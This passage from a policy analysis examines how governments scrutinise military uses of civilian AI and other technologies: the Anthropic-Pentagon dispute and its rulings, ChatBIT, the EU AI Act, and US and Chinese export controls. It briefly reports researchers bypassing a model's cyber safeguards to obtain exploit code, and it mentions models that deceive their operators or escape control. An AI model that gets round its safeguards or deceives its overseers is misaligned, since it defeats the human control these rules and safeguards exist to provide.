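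The Pentagon's leaders held that a supplier should have no say in lawful operations. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its lawyer Joel Thayer makes a similar argument. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

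Michael also gave two examples of what worried him. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, an officer planning a raid has good reason to want to know in advance whether the supplier will object.

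On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He called its concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a statement reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, it called the two threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

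The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, accusing the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks that same day and said it contained limits close to Anthropic's. The published wording may explain why the Pentagon accepted the agreement. It allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes and bars it from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit changes if the Pentagon changes its policy. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

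In May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, DW reported. Oracle soon became the eighth. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the announcement promised "lawful operational use". One contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that hundreds of Google employees had just urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because they would have no way of knowing about harmful uses.

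### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws at once. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

Section 3252, which dates from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco suspended that designation in March and set it aside on 27 August 2026. She read the law as covering hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, but its lawyers later conceded that the company had no access to a model once the Pentagon was running it. They then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, and Lin replied that many software suppliers could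 do that.

Lin also concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with thinking the company was a saboteur. Officials were also still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities. Lin relied on the Hesai appeal, decided nine days earlier, in addressing the lack of warning.

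The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Congress assigned review of such cases to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had ruled on DJI and Hesai. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court refused in April to suspend the designation during a war, weighing the Pentagon's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

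On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. He also treated the missing notice as harmless, since Anthropic's later reply had not changed Hegseth's mind.

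Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should be read more narrowly because it appears in the law beside sabotage and malicious acts, and that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

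The differences between the laws explain part of the split, and Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Hegseth tied his deadline to the contract clause before any designation, which supports Katsas. Yet a dispute over a clause explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why Hegseth banned contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic in the same post that accused the company of "arrogance". Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could just not buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon's best reply is that its contractors had built Claude into their own products, so ending its own purchases would not remove the model. But Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules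 could deal with subcontractors.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

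DJI and Anthropic both had policies against some military uses, but their good intentions helped neither company. Judge Friedman called DJI's policy irrelevant because armies could use its drones anyway, while Anthropic's policy was the reason for its supply-chain designation. Anthropic's case also breaks the pattern of American security measures falling mainly on foreign firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* points out that no Chinese AI company had received a supply-chain designation when the dispute began.

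### American models in Chinese military research

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They had described it in a paper that June. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy.

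Meta could do little more than object, because a downloaded copy of Llama runs on its owner's computers without contacting Meta. SpaceX, by contrast, can refuse service to a Starlink terminal. Published software mostly falls outside American export controls, so the researchers also did not need a licence from the US government.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence work. Its policy then forbade military use by everyone except the United States and its allies. This restriction was much like an end-user control, but Meta had written it and could not enforce it against the Chinese army, which it most obviously excluded.

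Companies that keep their weights private have more control, because they can close a customer's account. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but in July 2026 the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from both companies to train defence AI systems. Khlaaf and colleagues had described how someone can do this without access to a model's weights, by collecting enough of its answers to train another model.

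Chinese researchers also need Llama less than they did in 2024. By early 2026, people were downloading Chinese open models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, more often than American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Alibaba's Qwen family alone was the basis for over 40% of new models that developers adapted from existing ones. Chinese army laboratories would now lose little even if American licences were perfectly enforced.

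### What a usage policy tells a regulator

Formally, a usage policy is a promise from the customer to the company. Regulators are not party to it and can't hold the customer to it. The company can grant exceptions, as Meta did, or rewrite the policy, as OpenAI did. Google's pledge was instead a promise by the company to the public, but it lasted less than seven years.

A usage policy restrains a customer more when something besides the contract enforces it. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to refuse some requests and runs safeguards that can intervene during use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had some requests refused in 2025 because it was using that version. The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Judge Lin therefore called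 the policy for Pentagon work a "purely contractual limit".

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American command for the Middle East had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike that hit an Iranian school, he said he did not know. The military did not necessarily breach the company's ban on autonomous weapons, which allows Claude to suggest targets if a person approves each one. But the company had no way to find out whether the military had complied.

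Changes to a policy are better evidence of a company's plans than the policy itself. OpenAI removed its ban 18 months before the Pentagon announced the contracts of July 2025, and Google dropped its pledge five months before. An official who tracked these policies would have had early notice of both companies' plans. Tracking would not have worked for Meta, which left its text unchanged, or for Anthropic. Anthropic had the strictest remaining limits of the four, yet the Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024 and, in Lin's account, had not treated those limits as a security risk before the quarrel.

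A company's policy can also set a limit where the law doesn't. No federal law specifically covers an AI system that combines purchased data on millions of people, so for a time the main written limit on using Claude this way was a clause Anthropic drafted. Thayer's objection to this is serious, because voters did not choose Anthropic and can't remove it. But officials also acted alone in writing the Pentagon's clause. Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* cites a letter from national security experts who noted that the shift happened without public debate or authorisation from Congress. If Congress passed a law on either kind of use, "all lawful uses" would automatically include its limits, and the company's clause would matter much less.

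### Does military use escape attention?

*Mind the Gap*, published in October 2024, argued that the debate about dangerous AI had missed the military uses already under way. Officials and companies concentrated on whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues thought this risk was hypothetical and were more concerned with intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which involve locating an enemy and choosing what to attack.

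They blamed the rules as well as the debate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Hardly any model had reached that threshold in 2024, so the order did not cover the ones that armies were trying out. They thought controls on publishing model weights would not help either, because attackers can extract training data and copy a model's abilities through its public interface.

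Personal data is central to the argument. Companies train general models on text and pictures scraped from the internet, which include details of ordinary people's lives. These details help an army identify people and learn where they live and whom they know. Because no method reliably removes such details from a trained model, Khlaaf and colleagues suggested keeping personal data out of commercial models and possibly building separate models for the military.

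Their evidence of actual harm came mainly from Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli army used to choose targets in Gaza, and they acknowledged that none of these is a general-purpose model. For commercial models they had mostly sales pitches, such as one from Microsoft and one from Scale AI, which offered American special forces an "AI ammo-factory". The reported use of Claude in Iran has since strengthened their case. It also suggests that their reasoning about personal data matters less than they thought, because a model can sort the military's own intelligence without having learned anything about the people in it.

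The claim that such use escapes attention is only partly true. Officials who wanted to use the models knew about it. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework for AI in national security that barred some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Amodei and Michael argued in detail for three months about surveillance and weapons.

The public learned about the limits in the Pentagon's AI contracts because one supplier refused to sign, and about the contracts themselves because a news site went to court. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, Congress and the public often can't see whether military uses of AI comply with the laws of war and other safeguards, and the Pentagon may lack the data to check because companies own many of the systems. Rules for civilian AI don't fill this gap, and the European Union's AI Act exempts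 military uses altogether. *Mind the Gap* was right that rules about computing power would miss these uses, but an exemption or a secret contract would hide them even if every company advertised to armies.

### The dates and the lag

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI in August 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The White House framework came 14 months after the task force but just before Claude's documented use began. It restricted what agencies themselves could do, regardless of how companies described their products.

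The first official act against a particular company over military use was the designation of Anthropic in March 2026, 16 months after that use began. It was scrutiny of a usage policy for restricting the military too much, so it says little about whether civilian labels hide military uses. (The Commerce Department's order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 was a separate matter.)

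OpenAI's ban may have delayed open sales to the armed forces, but it did not stop Microsoft's 2023 pitch or the Pentagon's interest. In China, ChatBIT's builders published their work in June 2024, although Llama's usage policy plainly forbade such work. Meta first objected publicly more than four months later, after reporters had asked about it.

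## Government rules for frontier AI models: by purpose or by capability

A usage policy is a private contract, but governments have also written rules for AI models. The European Union's rules depend mostly on what a provider says its system is for, while American rules have depended on what a model can do.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing, and few or none for most others.

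A system's intended purpose largely determines its risk class, and officials look for that purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, text-sorting software is high-risk if the provider sells it for sorting job applicants, but not if the provider sells it for sorting invoices. Sales material therefore has a legal effect here that it lacks in export control. However, a customer who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes over the provider's duties.

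The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers justified the exclusion by citing the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and the international law that governs armed forces. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, whatever its stated purpose. Under Recital 24, it also applies when a company sells a system for civilian or police purposes and an army then uses it "with or without modification".

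General-purpose models, the kind behind AI assistants, have no single purpose to classify, so the EU AI Act sets separate duties for their providers. The Act defines these models by their ability to perform many distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

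### One model, three users

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a general-purpose model and sells it as an office assistant. The company must meet the duties for general-purpose models. Office help is not on the high-risk list, so for the assistant itself the company must do little more than make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

A French army unit then subscribes to the assistant and uses it to summarise intercepted messages. Later a defence contractor retrains a copy of the model on labelled messages and location records until it can rank people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers choose targets from the top of the list.

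The AI Act applies to neither military use. Both are subject to the law of war and to whatever requirements the French defence ministry sets for its suppliers. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who considers the procurement and certification standards for defence systems "de facto mandatory". The Lyon company must still meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, because it still sells the original model to offices.

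Finally, a city police force obtains the ranking software to look for members of a drug gang. Police work is not a military purpose, so the Act applies from the first day. Gambula told Besliu that even brief civilian use is enough. Profiling suspects is on the high-risk list, so the Act requires checks on the training data, documentation, human oversight and proof that the system complies. If the software predicted crimes from people's profiles alone, the Act would ban it.

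The ban already applies, but the high-risk duties do not. In July 2026 the EU moved their start date for law enforcement and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, told Besliu that a check at this stage comes too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed. The objection fits the example because the contractor's labels recorded an army's guesses about who was a fighter, and much of the data would be classified. No EU institution has the authority to track a defence system after its EU funding ends, so the police might be the only ones who know where the software came from.

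Labeling the product an office tool did not hide anything in this example, because the army's use would have been outside the Act's scope even if the Lyon company had advertised its assistant to generals.

### What export lists already cover

Export controls matter only if the Lyon company or the contractor sells abroad. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at SIPRI, found in a 2026 analysis that it is open to interpretation when existing control lists cover AI algorithms, training data and trained models, and that many governments are unclear about this themselves.

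The lists can treat a model as software or as technology. Software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if somebody "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" to reach the performance that the list controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition says technology can take the form of blueprints, formulae and "models", and Brockmann thinks this last word could conceivably include trained AI models. The word is a slim basis for control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that it has been in the American rules since at least 1996, long before anybody used it to mean a neural network.

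Brockmann suggests looking for signs of intent at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would rarely count as required for a weapon. Training data is better evidence of intent, since developers select and label it with a goal in mind. The Lyon contractor's collection of messages marked "fighter" or "civilian" would be strong evidence of special design. Many arms makers prepare their own data, which makes the resulting model easier to classify.

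There is no sign of such intent in an off-the-shelf assistant, and software in the public domain or on general sale is mostly exempt. Brockmann accepts that controls could not cover every widely useful model without seriously disrupting trade. The end-use controls remain, and they also cover unlisted software intended for weapons of mass destruction.

| Use of the Lyon model | AI Act | Export licence if the seller ships it abroad |
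|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | General-purpose duties for the model, few for the assistant | Normally none |
| Army summarises messages with the assistant | Outside the Act | Normally none, unless the country is under an arms embargo |
| Contractor's targeting version | Outside the Act | Probably needed, as software specially designed for military use |
| Police use of the targeting version | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Probably still needed |

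Even a clear rule is hard to enforce, because a company exports a model by sending a file, and authorities may need digital forensics to prove it. Brockmann also found that no treaty or export-control group has settled which military uses of AI deserve particular restraint. He wants governments to name some, such as fully autonomous weapons, and to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers.

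### Computing power as a substitute for purpose

Lawmakers have few features on which to base rules for a general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a model with a program that screens tenants. The screening program has one task, so a regulator can test it on past cases and knows what to worry about, mainly unfairness. A general-purpose model may write both children's stories and computer code, which carry quite different risks. Because its applications share no purpose, they have only technical features in common, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

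Wang and colleagues think that technical properties of AI models appeal to regulators because they are easy to measure, and that these properties are often poor proxies for harm. They recommend regulating uses and their effects, and setting technical thresholds only sparingly.

That advice works well for tenant screening, where a housing regulator can take over, but less well for military use. If the Lyon model moved from office use to the army, the authority taking over would be the defence ministry, which is also the user. A threshold on the model itself is crude, but it applies before anyone knows who will use the model.

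The American rules began with President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order named three dangers: helping people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model could meet the definition regardless of its maker's stated purpose, even if the maker had added safeguards.

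"Dual-use" here is more about good and bad uses than civilian and military ones. It covers a terrorist using a chatbot, and also a model that deceives its operators, even though such deception is not a military use.

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and under 12 days to reach the EU's 10²⁵. The order required reports on training plans and safety test results. President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). He could do so easily because the order was not a law, as the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* explains.

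Days before leaving office, the Biden administration had also published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule better known for limiting sales of AI chips. The rule created the first licence requirement for model weights. This requirement used the same computing threshold but exempted weights that a company had already published, so it would not have covered Llama.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "stifled American innovation". It stopped enforcing the rule, and the category for weights never took effect.

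### Early access for the government

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the administration's approach. The company withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) replaces the computing threshold with a test of capability. The order directs agencies to develop a classified procedure for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those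 partners together with officials. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Testing what a model can do partly answers Wang and colleagues' objection, because it measures a dangerous ability directly. But they also warn that benchmarks often predict performance on real tasks poorly. Outsiders can't check a classified benchmark, and the framework itself is also secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. It imposes no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

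### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

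On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

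Anthropic called this a misunderstanding. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic was defending its own product, but a rival could easily check its claims.

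The administration published no analysis, so its case is harder to assess. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

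American satellite regulators would first have asked whether foreign companies already sold something comparable. By that test, the Amazon findings gave little reason to restrict Fable, since a Chinese model could match them. The government had a better argument if it treated the findings as a warning. If researchers could get past the safeguards in three days, a foreign intelligence service with more time might reach the Mythos abilities underneath. Anthropic itself wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that somebody would probably find a way around all of a model's cyber safeguards eventually.

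The government had reason to fear state hackers. In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state, according to Geopolitical Monitor. But Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military-intelligence uses Fable made possible, and House members asked for the factual basis a week later in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

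On 26 June the department let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also rejects more harmless programming requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

### Is an answer an export?

The letter had two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which the department had never used. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence in a short list of countries, but officials applied it to all foreigners.

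The harder legal question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model remotely and never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of software as outside its rules. A bill in Congress would give the bureau the power to control remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.

The government would most likely reply that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation alone would not make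 access to a model an export.

The government could instead control a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, Rozenshtein has suggested that a single output could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Schematics for an advanced radar component might qualify. Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory and restricted the two models regardless of what they were asked. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority for the directive plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

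### Licensing without a licence

The same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that officials now decide when companies may release their best models, despite the disclaimer in the June order. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process.

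Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some observers suspected Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was the real reason for the June letter. The quarrel may explain why Anthropic got an order when OpenAI got a request. It can't explain the restrictions as a whole, because OpenAI also had to hold back its model despite being on good terms with the Pentagon.

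### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. The draft does not cover foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

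The draft therefore does not restrict what Lutnick's letter restricted. It is closer to Biden's rule on weights, which covered the model itself but exempted published weights. The exemptions suit China, whose open models are the most downloaded in the world, but they also let a foreign army download Qwen. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, and it promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

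### Whose military use?

Apart from the EU's high-risk rules, these measures depend little on what makers say their models are for. They differ more in whose use of the models they cover.

| Rule | Trigger | Main concern | The government's own forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose, or computing power for the largest models | Harm to people in civilian life | Excluded |
| US order, October 2023 | Computing power | Weapons and cyberattacks by misusers, loss of control | Separate framework |
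| US rule on weights, January 2025 | Computing power | Rival states | No export, so no licence |
| US order, June 2026 | Classified test of cyber ability | Hackers | Early access through the NSA |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Two named models | Foreign military intelligence | Not restricted |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Listed technologies | Misuse abroad, leakage to rivals | No export, so no licence |

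No rule in the table limits how the government that wrote it may use a model in war. Biden's administration covered its own agencies in a separate framework a year after the order, and the EU left military use to its member governments. In the first half of 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models for fear of foreign spies, after punishing the company for trying to limit how American forces could use them.

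The June order gives a new role to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the government can then examine them for a month before other partners can. A model that finds unknown flaws in software would be valuable for the NSA's interception work. The order calls for restrictions on how the government may use a model during that month, but the framework that could show whether they rule out spying has not been published. The NSA had a similar position under the old encryption controls.

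### The dates and the lag

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Biden's order made "dual-use" an official label for large models exactly 11 months later. The Pentagon had documented its interest less than three months before the order, when it set up its generative AI task force in August 2023. However, the order addressed misuse rather than the government's own use.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, excluded systems for exclusively military purposes. European officials had considered military use and decided to leave it out.

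Chinese researchers described their military version of Llama in June 2024. The American rule on model weights followed seven months later, but it would not have covered Llama and never took effect. The Commerce Department sent its letter seven months after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, and three days after the release of Fable 5.

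## Comparing the cases: does a civilian purpose delay scrutiny?

In three of the eight cases, governments regulated a technology before anyone documented soldiers using the civilian product. In the others, scrutiny came from less than three months to almost nine years after the first military use or interest, though American makers of self-driving cars have not yet faced any scrutiny. The table gives each lag in months, with a minus sign where scrutiny came first. Self-driving has two rows because its foreign and American makers had such different experiences.

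| Case | Stated purpose | First military use or interest | First scrutiny | Trigger | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Military navigation, with a civilian service promised in 1983 | Troops rely on the civilian signal, September 1990 | Deliberate error in the signal, March 1990 | None; the military's own plan | −6 |
| Encryption | Privacy and secure business | Undated, but no earlier than the first public standard in 1977 | Export control, about 1950 | Nearly all buyers were governments | Below −300 |
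| Satellite imagery | Mapping, farming, science | Gulf War, early 1991 | Licence law, July 1984 | Plan to commercialise imaging | −78 |
| Consumer drones | Aerial photography | Islamic State video, August 2014 | Chinese export rules, July 2023 | War in Ukraine | 107 |
| Starlink | Internet for households | Air Force contract, December 2018; combat, March 2022 | Senate committee inquiry, September 2023 | Musk's refusal to cover Crimea | 57 or 18 |
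| Self-driving, American makers | Road safety | Desert race, March 2004 | None known | None | 273 so far |
| Self-driving, Hesai's lidar | Road safety | Chinese government project, November 2017 | Pentagon list, January 2024 | Ties to a Chinese ministry | 74 |
| AI usage policies (Anthropic) | General assistance, with limits on military use | Use by US agencies, November 2024 | Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Refusal to drop the limits | 16 |
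| Frontier model rules | General assistance | Pentagon task force, August 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 | Fear of misuse | Under 3 |

Officials reacted late to fighters using a civilian product only in the drone case, and those officials were Chinese. In the other cases with a positive lag, officials were reacting to something else. Senator Jack Reed objected to Musk withholding Starlink from an ally. The Pentagon listed Hesai because of its ties to the Chinese state and punished Anthropic for restricting military use. Biden's order dealt mainly with terrorists, hackers and models that escape control.

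### Agencies, rules and attention

A civilian label could delay scrutiny of military uses by sending a product to a civil agency. Aviation regulators spent years on drones' altitude, radio regulators on Starlink's spectrum, and road-safety regulators on self-driving crashes, while armies took up all three technologies. But American imaging satellites also went to a civil agency, NOAA, which screened them for security because Congress had written national security into the law. In the Starlink and self-driving cases, the Pentagon was already a customer or sponsor, so the government knew about the military uses regardless of what the civil agency asked.

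Drones are the best candidate for a case in which a civilian purpose delayed scrutiny of military uses. The US aviation rules of 2016 did not address combat, although the Pentagon already knew of the threat. But the civil agency does not appear to have been the obstacle, because the delay continued after security officials took action on the drone maker DJI. The US Army did so in 2017 and the Commerce Department in 2020, and neither action addressed combat use.

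Gaps in the rules explain more of the delays. Export officials had authority over drones, GPS receivers, car lidar and AI models, but the limits they had set did not cover consumer drones, receivers in slow weapons, car sensors or published model weights. Officials plainly knew about the military use of drones and GPS receivers, but any limit low enough to cover the weapons would also have covered holiday photographers' drones or airliners' receivers.

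There is no clear example of officials who had both the authority and a suitable rule but didn't think to look for military uses. The closest case is Meta, which objected to the Chinese military assistant built on Llama only after reporters asked about it, but Meta is not a regulator. Inattention leaves few records, so the lack of an example here is weak evidence that it never happened.

### Market size

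A technology may lack rules because its civilian label reassured regulators, or because millions of civilians own it. Facial recognition helps to separate these explanations because some of its makers openly sell to armies and police.

In a November 2025 SIPRI study of facial recognition, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta observe that states are often unwilling to use export controls on technologies that are common in commercial civilian products. People use facial recognition to unlock phones and approve payments. The US Army reportedly hired RealNetworks in 2023 to put its software on a small drone for special operations. Israel has reportedly used Corsight AI's technology in Gaza, and banks and shops also use the company's systems. Herta markets its software to police, stadiums and retailers.

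None of this has led to a specific control on facial recognition in the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed its own control on facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. It took comments until September, and SIPRI found no evidence that the department ever adopted the rule. The European Commission wanted to name biometrics in the surveillance controls of the EU's 2021 export regulation, but companies and member states worried about the effect on European firms, and the final text left the term out.

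The remaining European control depends on a product's purpose in a way that helps most sellers. It covers equipment specially designed for covert surveillance. EU guidelines require covert surveillance to be the "main purpose" of the design, and they exclude ordinary surveillance cameras. The control therefore doesn't apply to equipment designed for open surveillance, even if the customer is a repressive police force.

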